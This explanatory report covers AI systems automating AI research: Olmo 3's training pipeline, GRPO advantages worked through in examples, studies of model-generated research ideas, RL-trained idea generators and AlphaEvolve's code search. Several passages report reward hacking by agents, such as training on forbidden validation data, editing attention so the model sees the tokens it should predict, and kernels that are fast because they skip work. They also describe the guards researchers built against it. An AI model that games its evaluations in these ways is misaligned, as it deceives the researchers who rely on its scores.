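# Automating AI research: ideas, training algorithms and reinforcement learning

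## The steps of building an AI model, and what people do by hand

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of making other AI systems: thinking of a method, coding it, running the experiment and reading the results. Most of the systems that do this work are agents, which are language models that act over many steps by running commands, writing code and reading the output. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any use of AI to carry out some or all of the research pipeline, from generating a few hypotheses to running the whole pipeline with teams of artificial researchers.

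"Automating AI research" can describe very different situations. OpenAI reported that agents in its research organisation did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A month later, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) stated that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Both statements can be true because building a model takes many kinds of work, and some are much easier to hand over to AI than others.

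### One model, from raw text to release

Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has made public an unusual amount about how people built it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage, and the team released the data, the code and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. The larger models have 32 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The team first chose what the model should be good at (long reasoning, code, calling outside tools and following instructions), and that choice shaped which texts they looked for.

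Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", for example, training makes "Paris" more probable. Trillions of these predictions produce a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Much of the human work at this stage went into preparing the text. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents, wrote filters that cut these to 38.8 billion, and removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. For academic PDFs, annotators worked out by trial which kinds of document to exclude for privacy. A bank statement must be excluded, but a conference paper can stay even though it may contain the same name and employer.

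The team then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of better material, a shorter stage it calls midtraining. The work at this stage looks more like research. One idea was to generate 100 problems similar to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and write out solutions in Python and in conversational English. To test such an idea, the team typically trained a model briefly on 5 billion tokens of the candidate data mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared it with a model trained only on web text. In a smaller trial of the MATH idea, the model scored 13.2 points higher on that benchmark than it had before the trial. For mathematics alone, the team considered 25 data sources, ran 80 trials and kept five sources.

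Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from examples of good answers. One example might pair the request "Summarise this email in one sentence" with a well-written summary, and training makes the model more likely to write that summary when given that request. After SFT, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through preference tuning, on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

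These stages need settings that theory does not supply. For SFT, the team tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours on evaluation and on choosing a version to keep. The learning rate governs how far each training step moves the weights. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory of RL in particular is less developed, so they had to run several experiments to find good settings. People also had to keep the runs going. The final RL runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability. After the first release, the team judged its best RL run worth extending, trained it for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

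The first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That sum leaves out most of the research, because the team had already worked out the recipe (the data, the algorithm, the settings and the order of stages) on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives a fuller account of the compute used to pre-train SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The main run used 276,480 GPU-hours. More than a hundred trial runs, together with debugging and a forced restart, used another 161,280.

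### The parts of a reinforcement learning run

For RL, people have to supply a task, a reward and an update rule, and write the training code that joins them. The task might be to answer an arithmetic question, such as "What is 17 × 6?" The reward is a number that scores each attempt. For this question, a few lines of code can return 1 if the final answer is 102 and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a verifiable reward because it comes from a fixed check. Essay quality has no such check, so a laboratory may instead use a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output. The update rule is the formula that turns attempts and rewards into a change of the weights.

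Suppose the model makes four attempts, or rollouts, and answers 102, 96, 112 and 102. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. One widely used update rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), comes from the DeepSeekMath project, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. It does not use the raw rewards. It computes for each answer a group-relative advantage, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out as follows:

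advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean here is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 96 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 112 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 102 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of the tokens in the two wrong ones. An older rule, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second network to estimate how well an attempt is likely to do. GRPO doesn't need that network because it compares each answer with the other answers to the same question.

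If all four answers are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question (a small constant in the formula's denominator prevents a division by zero). If only one is right, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the three wrong ones get −0.58 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The advantages also depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by three instead of four when averaging the squared deviations gives advantages of ±0.87 in the table above. GRPO also has a clip, taken from PPO, that curbs how far an update moves the probability of a token, and *OR Else* is an attempt to replace the clip without changing the advantages.

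### The search loop and its four jobs

People choose a data source, a learning rate or an update rule in much the same way, and the pattern fits in five lines:

```
while budget remains:
    change = propose(best, history)
    result = execute(best, change)
    score  = evaluate(result)
    best, history = decide(best, change, score, history)
```

Hugging Face's team ran this loop by hand. They started from a design that others had already proven, changed one thing, and tested it against the unchanged version. If the change helped, they added it to the baseline and tested the next change against that.

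The loop consists of four jobs. Proposing is picking the change to try. Executing includes writing the code, launching the run and repairing it when it crashes, and much of this is ordinary software engineering. Scoring turns the outcome into something that people or programs can compare. Deciding includes choosing whether to keep a change, which line of work should get the next month of computing time, when to stop, and whether a result from a small model justifies the big run.

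Any one of these can be automated while people still do the rest. The Olmo 3 team did this when it set the proportions of its pre-training data. A program drew many random mixtures, trained a 30-million-parameter model on each, and scored the models. A regression on those scores then predicted which mixture would do best. People defined the categories of text and capped how often any category could repeat, and the rest ran without anyone judging individual mixtures.

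*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates designing and interpreting experiments from coding and running them, in order to measure the first job on its own. A model called the Researcher describes experiments in words and interprets the results, but never writes experiment code. A second agent, identical in every run, implements and runs each experiment, and a script scores the results. Jaffe and Sherburn could therefore replace the Researcher with human experts and keep everything else the same. On average, the best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is evidence about designing experiments for a given problem, since Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, and chose them for their quick feedback and easily verified results.

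Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work much more finely, into over sixty tasks. It splits a task whenever AI might take over the parts at very different times. It also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large parts of the task, but a person still makes the decisions. At 4, AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves the work. When a laboratory is said to have automated a step, it is useful to ask which of the four jobs the claim covers and where it falls on a scale like this.

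Well before language-model agents existed, researchers were automating parts of the loop by using programs to search for network architectures and learn parts of the training algorithm. These programs mostly chose from options that a person had written, much as the Olmo 3 mixing program could only vary the proportions of given categories. But an agent can propose any change it can write as code, and systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve search over whole programs this way.

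### Why a cheap, trustworthy score makes a step easier to hand over

The loop can work with mostly bad proposals if scoring them is quick. When a test takes seconds, an agent can try a thousand changes even if 990 of them are useless. But the proposals have to be good if a person must read each result, because the loop then runs only as fast as that person. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research systems, says that computational and formal sciences became the main testbed for these systems because feedback there is fast and explicit.

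A score's reliability matters as much as its cost, because the loop keeps whatever scores highest, including changes that score well for the wrong reason. Hugging Face gives the example of training on Wikipedia, which produces a lower loss (the error in predicting the next token) than training on web pages because the next token is easier to guess, but does not necessarily produce a more capable model. An agent told to minimise that loss and free to choose its data could do so by filling the training set with encyclopedia articles. Agents also break explicit rules. In *TasteVal*, the most common violation was training on the validation data, which every task forbids; it accounted for a third of all invalid submissions. Researchers use the term reward hacking for raising a score without doing what it is meant to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn guarded against one form of it by showing the Researcher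 only validation scores and ranking the runs on a separate test set.

A valid score can still be too noisy to use. Small models often do no better than chance on mathematics and code, so two data sources may look equal when one is clearly better at full size. In its small trials, the Olmo 3 team therefore measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer instead of whether it got the answer right. The team dropped some benchmarks, including a set of yes-or-no questions on which models tended to swing between always giving the more common answer and always giving the less common one. It also kept four benchmarks out of the development suite to check that it had not simply tuned the model to the tests it used during development. People did all of this work, and it had to come before a program could be left to use the score unsupervised.

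The trade-off between how little compute a trial uses and how far its result can be trusted is sharpest when researchers are deciding what to scale up. For its SmolLM3 trials, Hugging Face trained the model at its full size of 3 billion parameters, but on 100 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the 11 trillion in the main run. In its experience, a change that hurts at small scale can safely be ruled out, but a change that helps needs longer trials before anyone can expect it to carry over. Even after more than a hundred trials, the team had to restart the main run after a trillion tokens because of a problem that appeared only at scale. Researchers making such decisions have very few scores to learn from, and each score takes a lot of compute to produce.

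Researchers expected this unevenness. In Epoch AI's 2024 *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, all the participants said that automation over the following five years would centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and not on forming hypotheses or analysing results. The *TasteVal* result suggests that they underestimated how well AI could design experiments, at least where a script can score the outcome. They seem to have been more accurate about choosing problems, because *AutoResearch AI* still describes current systems as weak at selecting problems, judging whether a result is significant and knowing when to stop.

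## Proposing research ideas and choosing which to test

Current systems may be weak at choosing a problem, but once a person has chosen one, a language model can propose thousands of changes. Most of the proposals repeat each other, and many of the rest do not work. Picking the few worth testing is harder than generating them.

### From a reading list to a shortlist

People who automate the search for research ideas usually give a model some literature and past results, have it generate many candidates, drop duplicates and known work, rank the rest, test the top few and feed the results back. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, built a simple version of everything up to the ranking and reported how many ideas each step removed. Their system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose new ways of prompting language models, for instance to reduce factual errors.

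The model wrote its own queries to Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and collected up to 120 papers. It then scored them on relevance, whether they reported experiments and how likely they were to inspire a project. Each request for ideas included the titles and abstracts of ten papers, drawn at random from the highest-scoring ones. Papers give the model something to build on and help it avoid repeating existing work. Results from earlier experiments on the same code, where they exist, are more specific, but a prompt full of past successes encourages small variations on them. Drawing the papers at random is an easy way to keep the inputs varied.

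The system then had the model generate 4,000 short ideas per topic, because ideas cost little and only a small fraction would be any good. Each prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and instructed the model not to repeat them, but it still did. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) were distinct, and the share of new ones fell from batch to batch until the number of distinct ideas levelled off. Beyond that point, more sampling from the same prompt is mostly wasted, and the money is probably better spent on a different model or framing of the problem.

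To find the duplicates, Si and colleagues turned each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They dropped any idea whose similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8, a threshold they chose by looking at pairs of ideas. A lower threshold saves experiments but discards ideas that differ in a single detail, which can matter a lot in a training method. If a test takes minutes, a higher threshold makes sense.

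This filter compares ideas only with each other, so it cannot catch ideas that somebody has already published. Finding those requires a literature search for every surviving idea. The search is necessary if the goal is a publication, but less so if the goal is a better model, since a known method may still improve it.

Claude gave poorly calibrated scores when it rated one paper at a time, but it did better at comparing two. Given one accepted and one rejected conference submission, both rewritten as proposals, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The system therefore ranked ideas through a five-round tournament. Each round paired ideas that had a similar number of points, and the winner of each pair gained a point. For 200 ideas this takes 500 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 19,900.

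The ranker did much worse on the new ideas. When it had to distinguish the quarter that experts rated highest from the quarter they rated lowest, it agreed with them 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts were not much more consistent with each other, as two halves of the panel agreed only 56.1% of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work that found another weakness in model judges, which is that their paper reviews focus on technical validity and give novelty less attention than expert reviews do.

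### What became of the ideas when people carried them out

The 2024 study mainly tested whether experts would rate the model's ideas as highly as researchers' ideas. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing each wrote one idea, and the system generated one on the same topic as each. A language model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style so that the writing would not reveal the source, and 79 experts wrote 298 blind reviews. On a scale of 1 to 10, the human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty and the model's ideas 5.64. The difference held whether Si and colleagues analyzed the scores by review, by idea or by reviewer. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

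The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. A bigger problem is that nobody had yet tried any of the ideas.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out these ideas. Each chose preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got the model's. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method itself. A panel of 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects. The table gives the average scores of the 43 ideas before and after they were carried out.

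| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and the model's lead disappeared. The human ideas ended with higher averages, but with one data point per idea, none of the final differences is statistically significant. Counting every review separately makes some of them significant, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The study therefore doesn't establish that the human ideas turned out better, though people sometimes cite it as showing that.

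The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before execution, they often wrote that an idea would be exciting if it worked. Afterwards, they could see whether it had worked, and they noticed weak baselines, missing analyses and high computing costs. The model had also proposed some unrealistic experiments. In six projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, although excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

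Scores before execution correlated only weakly with scores afterwards in most cases, which may be the most useful result for someone choosing which ideas to test. For excitement about the model's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. The scores are mainly of historical interest, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models and the ideas were all about prompting. The difficulty of judging a proposal by reading it probably depends less than the scores do on who or what wrote it.

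### Predicting the winner before running anything

A model might still learn to predict which ideas will work better, even though the reviewers could not. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could pick the better of two ideas, such as which of two methods for jailbreaking a model has the higher success rate. Frontier models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that retrieved relevant papers.

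Training seems to make models better at predicting which research ideas will work. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of published methods from benchmark leaderboards. They removed names and results from the descriptions and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict which method had scored higher. It was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training.

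Mule and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. A model that guesses at random each time would score 25%, but one that chooses at random once per pair and keeps that choice when the order is swapped would score 50%. A score below 50% therefore does not show that a model can pick winners. On 705 pairs from fields outside language processing, the fine-tuned model scored 45.7%, GPT-5 scored 46.0% and the best trained variant scored 49.1%. That variant scored 67.5% on a separate set of 1,750 pairs from the 2025 study.

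The team also used reinforcement learning to train versions to reason before answering, but their explanations were weak. One version stopped producing any reasoning partway through training. Another gave superficial reasons, such as that one idea was "more recent", although neither idea's description included a date.

The training pairs also differ from the ideas a laboratory has to sort, because both methods in a pair had made it into a paper and many new ideas never would. Mule and colleagues suggest using their model to shortlist ideas but have not measured how much that would help. On this evidence, a predictor looks safer for deciding which experiments to run first than for discarding ideas.

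### Running every idea

If experiments are cheap enough, a program can skip most of the judging and run everything. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that takes ideas in plain English and returns a benchmark score for each. It has three parts:

1. The *implementer* sends each idea and the existing code to a language model, which writes ten alternative sets of code changes. If a set does not fit the existing code, the model gets up to two chances to repair it. The implementer keeps the first set that fits.
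2. The *scheduler* works out what hardware the experiment needs and waits for it to become free.
3. The *worker* runs the experiment and uploads the score and logs, or stops if the code crashes.

The team gave it two problems. The pre-training task was to improve the training of a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. It comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to reach a fixed validation loss as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. During the search, each run lasted 25 minutes and was scored as 1 divided by the final loss. The post-training task was to improve on GRPO when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems from the MATH benchmark. Each run had a fixed length, and its score was the highest validation accuracy reached during the run.

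Both tasks needed protection against reward hacking. During early development, models several times changed the attention mechanism so that the network could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. The team added an evaluation function that predicts one token at a time, and for the MATH task it put the validation code in a file the system could not change.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas, 84% produced a valid result on the post-training task and about 90% on the pre-training task. When GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, the rates were 42% and 78%. A failed run may therefore reflect the implementer more than the idea. Most failures came from complicated changes or from software that was not installed, so the system favors simple ideas even before any learning starts.

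Even a valid score applies to only one implementation of an idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no access to the literature, suggested rewarding answers for differing from the other answers in their group. This closely resembles a method from a paper of the previous three months, but a version of the idea reached only 19.2% accuracy in this system, compared with 48.0% for the unmodified code.

To learn from the scores, the team first used evolutionary search, which keeps the model fixed and changes only what goes into its prompt. The first round consisted of fresh ideas, 50 for post-training or 80 for pre-training. In the next round, half the requests showed the model ideas that had beaten the baseline and asked for variants that combined their strengths. The other half showed a random sample of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. Later rounds put more weight on variants.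 Variants make quick progress, but a search that produces nothing else never changes strategy. Ten rounds gave these results:

| Task | Baseline | Best from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy, higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training (time to target loss, lower is better) | 35.9 min | 19.7 min | 2.1 min |

The human results come from very different competitors. The post-training figure is from the best student entry in a Stanford graduate class that had the same assignment and time limit. The pre-training figure is from the top entry on the public speedrun leaderboard in December 2025, and the search's best recipe takes more than nine times as long.

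Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the 69.4% result in the second round after the initial batch. It found that a simpler rule worked better than GRPO here. The rule kept the comparison with the group average but dropped the clip and the reweighting that corrects for attempts made by a slightly older version of the model. The rest was careful tuning of settings. Sonnet's later rounds brought no further improvement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

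Over three rounds, GPT-5 with feedback clearly beat GPT-5 sampling the same number of ideas without it. But the search chose the winning recipes using the same validation set as the reported scores, which favours lucky runs. The 0.6-point lead over the best student is also small. The team did not test whether the winning recipes help on larger models or other data.

### Why reinforcement learning raised the average but not the best

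Si and colleagues also trained the idea generator, using GRPO on Qwen3-30B, an open model. The reward was the experiment's score, or zero if the idea failed to run. The model generated every idea from the same prompt, and each update compared 256 ideas for post-training or 128 for pre-training. Each pre-training idea needed eight GPUs, so a batch of 128 occupied 1,024.

The training worked by the usual measure, the average score. The average post-training score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, and the average pre-training score rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The best score in each round fluctuated without a clear trend. The best score is what matters for research, because a laboratory needs only one idea that beats its current method and can discard the rest.

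A small invented example shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a model proposes four simple ideas that all run and match the baseline of 48, and four elaborate ones, of which three crash and one scores 64. The mean is 32 and the standard deviation is about 25.3, so GRPO assigns these advantages:

| Kind of idea | Scores | Advantages | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 48, 48, 48, 48 | +0.63 each | +2.53 |
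| Elaborate | 0, 0, 0, 64 | −1.26, −1.26, −1.26, +1.26 | −2.53 |

The idea that scored 64 is reinforced most strongly, but the three crashes discourage elaborate ideas more than that one success encourages them. Repeated updates therefore make elaborate ideas rarer. If the model ends up proposing eight simple ideas, the mean score rises from 32 to 48, but the maximum falls from 64 to 48. An evolutionary search would have kept the idea that scored 64 and built on it.

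The ideas in the pre-training run narrowed in a similar way. Two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start and 119 of 128 by the end: swapping one standard normalisation layer for another, and averaging the weights of successive versions of the model. The model's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning had crashed more often, probably because they were more complicated, so training favoured short reasoning.

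Fewer crashes could account for much of the rise in the average. The baseline's loss of 3.255 corresponds to a score of 0.307. If every idea that ran had only matched the baseline, the average would still have risen from 0.194 to 0.246 as the share of ideas that ran rose from 63% to 80%.

The team tried three remedies and stopped each trial early. Adding earlier ideas and their scores to the prompt did not significantly improve results. A bonus for length kept the reasoning long but did not raise the total reward. A penalty for resembling the previous round's ideas kept the ideas varied, but their scores were not markedly better than before.

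The same tension appears without any training. GPT-5's changes to the pre-training algorithm gave an average loss of 3.894, far worse than the 3.254 from its changes to settings. But its best algorithmic change reached 3.170, better than the 3.195 from its best change to settings. A reward based on the average would have steered it towards changing settings.

### Other rewards for an idea generator

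Reinforcement learning from execution results has worked better in a narrower setting. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, split the work between an agent that writes code and a second model, the Ideator, that only gives advice. Their tasks came from MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. When the coding agent gets stuck, it can ask the Ideator for help. The Ideator receives the task, the current code and score, and everything the agent has tried, then suggests one next action.

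The reward is +1 if the suggestion improves the score when the agent carries it out, 0 if it doesn't or if the code fails, and −1 if the suggestion is in the wrong format. The team trained Qwen3-8B this way on 1,000 such moments from ten competitions and tested it on 51 others. On the scale below, 0 is the worst human score in a competition and 100 is the best. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the code in every case.

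| Source of advice | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 58.5 | 60.9 |

Here the best result rose along with the average, possibly because the Ideator trained on 1,000 different situations and no single suggestion would have worked in all of them. Qwen3-30B had trained on one prompt repeatedly. The two results are not strictly comparable, though, because "best" here means the best of three complete runs, while for Qwen3-30B it meant the best of a batch of ideas. The reward is also the same for a tiny improvement and a breakthrough, so it does not encourage the model to take risks.

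As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the Ideator with a fixed message telling the agent to keep improving its solution. On 22 easier competitions, the average was 69.7 without help, 75.0 with the fixed message and 80.1 with advice from Claude Sonnet 3.5. They call the fixed message's effect small, but on these averages it is about half the gain seen with Claude's advice.

Rewards like this require a complete experiment for every proposed idea. For training, the team chose competitions whose solutions usually run within 20 minutes, and still spread the work over 128 GPUs. This approach is impractical for ideas that take a week to test.

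*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model to write research plans without running experiments. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and a rubric, a checklist of what a good plan for that goal should contain. For example, one goal was to improve the documentation that language models rely on when they use software tools. Its rubric required the method to be fully automatic and to have a rule for when to stop revising. The model in training saw only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model, which also saw the rubric, graded the plan, and the reward was the share of rubric items the plan satisfied. The grader didn't need to be stronger than the writer because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one.

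Longer plans satisfy more items, so the team capped them at 750 words. The grader could still be fooled. After about 120 training steps, its scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the plans filled up with unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

*DeepInnovator* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also derives its reward from papers, but it rewards improvement between drafts. The model reads a summary of the work that a paper cites, proposes an idea and revises it over several rounds. A scorer that knows the paper's actual idea rates each new version and the previous one, and the reward is the difference. A separate model writes the criticism that guides each revision but doesn't affect the reward, so the idea generator isn't rewarded for satisfying the critic. The model may still be able to increase its total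 reward by starting with a poor draft, because if the scorer is consistent, the differences add up to the final score minus the first.

To test the rubric method, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and 73.4% of the time they thought it would lead to better results. They also found its plans less feasible and somewhat less clear about how to carry them out. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so these judgments, like the early ratings of Claude's ideas, were made without experimental results. Those early ratings dropped by almost two points for effectiveness once researchers had done the experiments.

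## Searching for faster training code, architectures and optimisers

Training code is one of the easiest parts of AI research to automate because anyone can run a new version and time it. The same kind of search can also change a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or its optimiser (the formula that sets how far each training step moves each weight). Testing those changes takes longer because it requires training a model first.

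### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. People supply a program and a way to score it, and the system searches for better versions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, illustrate the search with a program that trains an image classifier:

1. A person writes a complete working program and puts comments around the parts that may change, here the network and its settings. The person also writes an evaluation function, which runs the program and returns one or more scores.
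2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database and builds a prompt from it, some earlier programs and their scores. In the example, an earlier program classifies 79.6% of images correctly and the current one 86.2%. The person can add background such as equations or papers.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of an exact piece of the current code and its replacement. Here it goes from three network blocks to six and swaps the optimiser Adam for AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.
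4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and scores the new program. The person can order the tests from cheap to expensive, so that weak candidates drop out early.
5. The new program enters the database with its scores, and a later round may build on it.

AlphaEvolve sometimes builds on programs other than the current best, because a program that scores slightly worse may contain an idea that leads to a better one two edits later. Its database borrows from MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each of several kinds, and from island models, which let several populations develop mostly separately. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one they cared about, perhaps because it gave the language model more varied examples.

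FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system from 2023, ran the same cycle on a much smaller scale. It evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, needed tests that finished within 20 minutes on one CPU, and used millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, can use hours of accelerator time on one test, and needs only thousands of samples. The difference in sample count matters most for training code, because a million five-minute training runs would take more than nine years on one GPU, while 4,000 would take two weeks.

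Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by switching them off one at a time on two mathematical problems. Results got worse when every prompt contained only the original program, and when they removed the background information. On one problem, multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications, results also got worse when they used only a small language model or let the system change only the loss function.

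The matrix problem is close to AI research because the program that AlphaEvolve evolved was itself training code. The program began as a standard gradient descent search. In one line of development, 15 successive edits changed the optimiser, the starting values, the loss function and the ranges of the settings. They also added random noise to encourage exploration and a penalty that pushed the answer towards whole and half numbers. The evolved code found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method that also works recursively on larger matrices, from 1969, needed 49.

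### One change, from proposal to measured gain

The easiest change to follow from start to finish is a formula for Google's data centres. Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines, has to avoid filling a machine's memory while many of its processors are idle, because no further job can use those processors. It therefore scores each suitable machine and, other objectives aside, sends the job to the one with the highest score.

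AlphaEvolve started from the scoring formula that Google already used. A simulator replayed past workloads to test each candidate, and the search arrived at this:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it:

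| Machine | Free before the job | c | m | Score | Free after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 processors, 16 GB |
| B | 40 processors, 20 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 | 36 processors, 4 GB |
| C | 16 processors, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 12 processors, 48 GB |

Machine B scores worst because the job would leave 36 processors with only 4 GB between them. The two fractions at the end of the formula produce this result because they add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of processors and memory, and to more when it doesn't. The terms c and m then put C ahead of A because C has more room.

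Novikov and colleagues tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, and it beat the old one. Google then deployed it in all its data centres, where measurements matched the simulator's results. On average, it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. The formula had been in use for more than a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

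The search was also fairly safe because Borg had already checked that every machine on the list could run the job. A bad formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it. The resulting formula is short enough for an engineer to read and debug, which is one reason the team preferred this approach to training a neural network for scheduling.

### Google's other gains, and what it compared them with

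The size of a gain depends heavily on how good the old code was. In each of these cases, AlphaEvolve's gains were over code that experts or a compiler had already optimised. All the figures are Google's own.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Baseline | Gain | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block sizes in a kernel used to train Gemini | Rule designed by experts | 23% faster on average | Matrix shapes kept out of the search |
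| Data-centre scheduling | Formula already in use | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Unseen workloads, then live measurements |
| An attention kernel for running a model on GPUs | Code already optimised by a compiler | 32% faster | Random inputs, then confirmation by experts |

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. A kernel that multiplies large matrices works on them in blocks. With small blocks, the chip wastes time moving data, while large ones may not fit in its fast memory, and the best size varies with the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote versions of a rule for choosing the size, and the team scored each one by the kernel's running time on real chips. The rule can't produce a wrong answer, because it affects only how the kernel divides up the multiplication.

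The 23% gain reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel had accounted for about 5% of training time. Novikov and colleagues say the search took days and replaced several months of engineering work, but Google's announcement says it replaced weeks of work.

A kernel search that can change the calculation needs a correctness check as well as a timer. Otherwise it may find code that is fast because it skips the work, as happened with some of the speed-ups that the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in 2025.

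A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system had also found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, in two days instead of months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. It also does not describe Klarna's old code, so it is hard to tell how impressive the doubling is.

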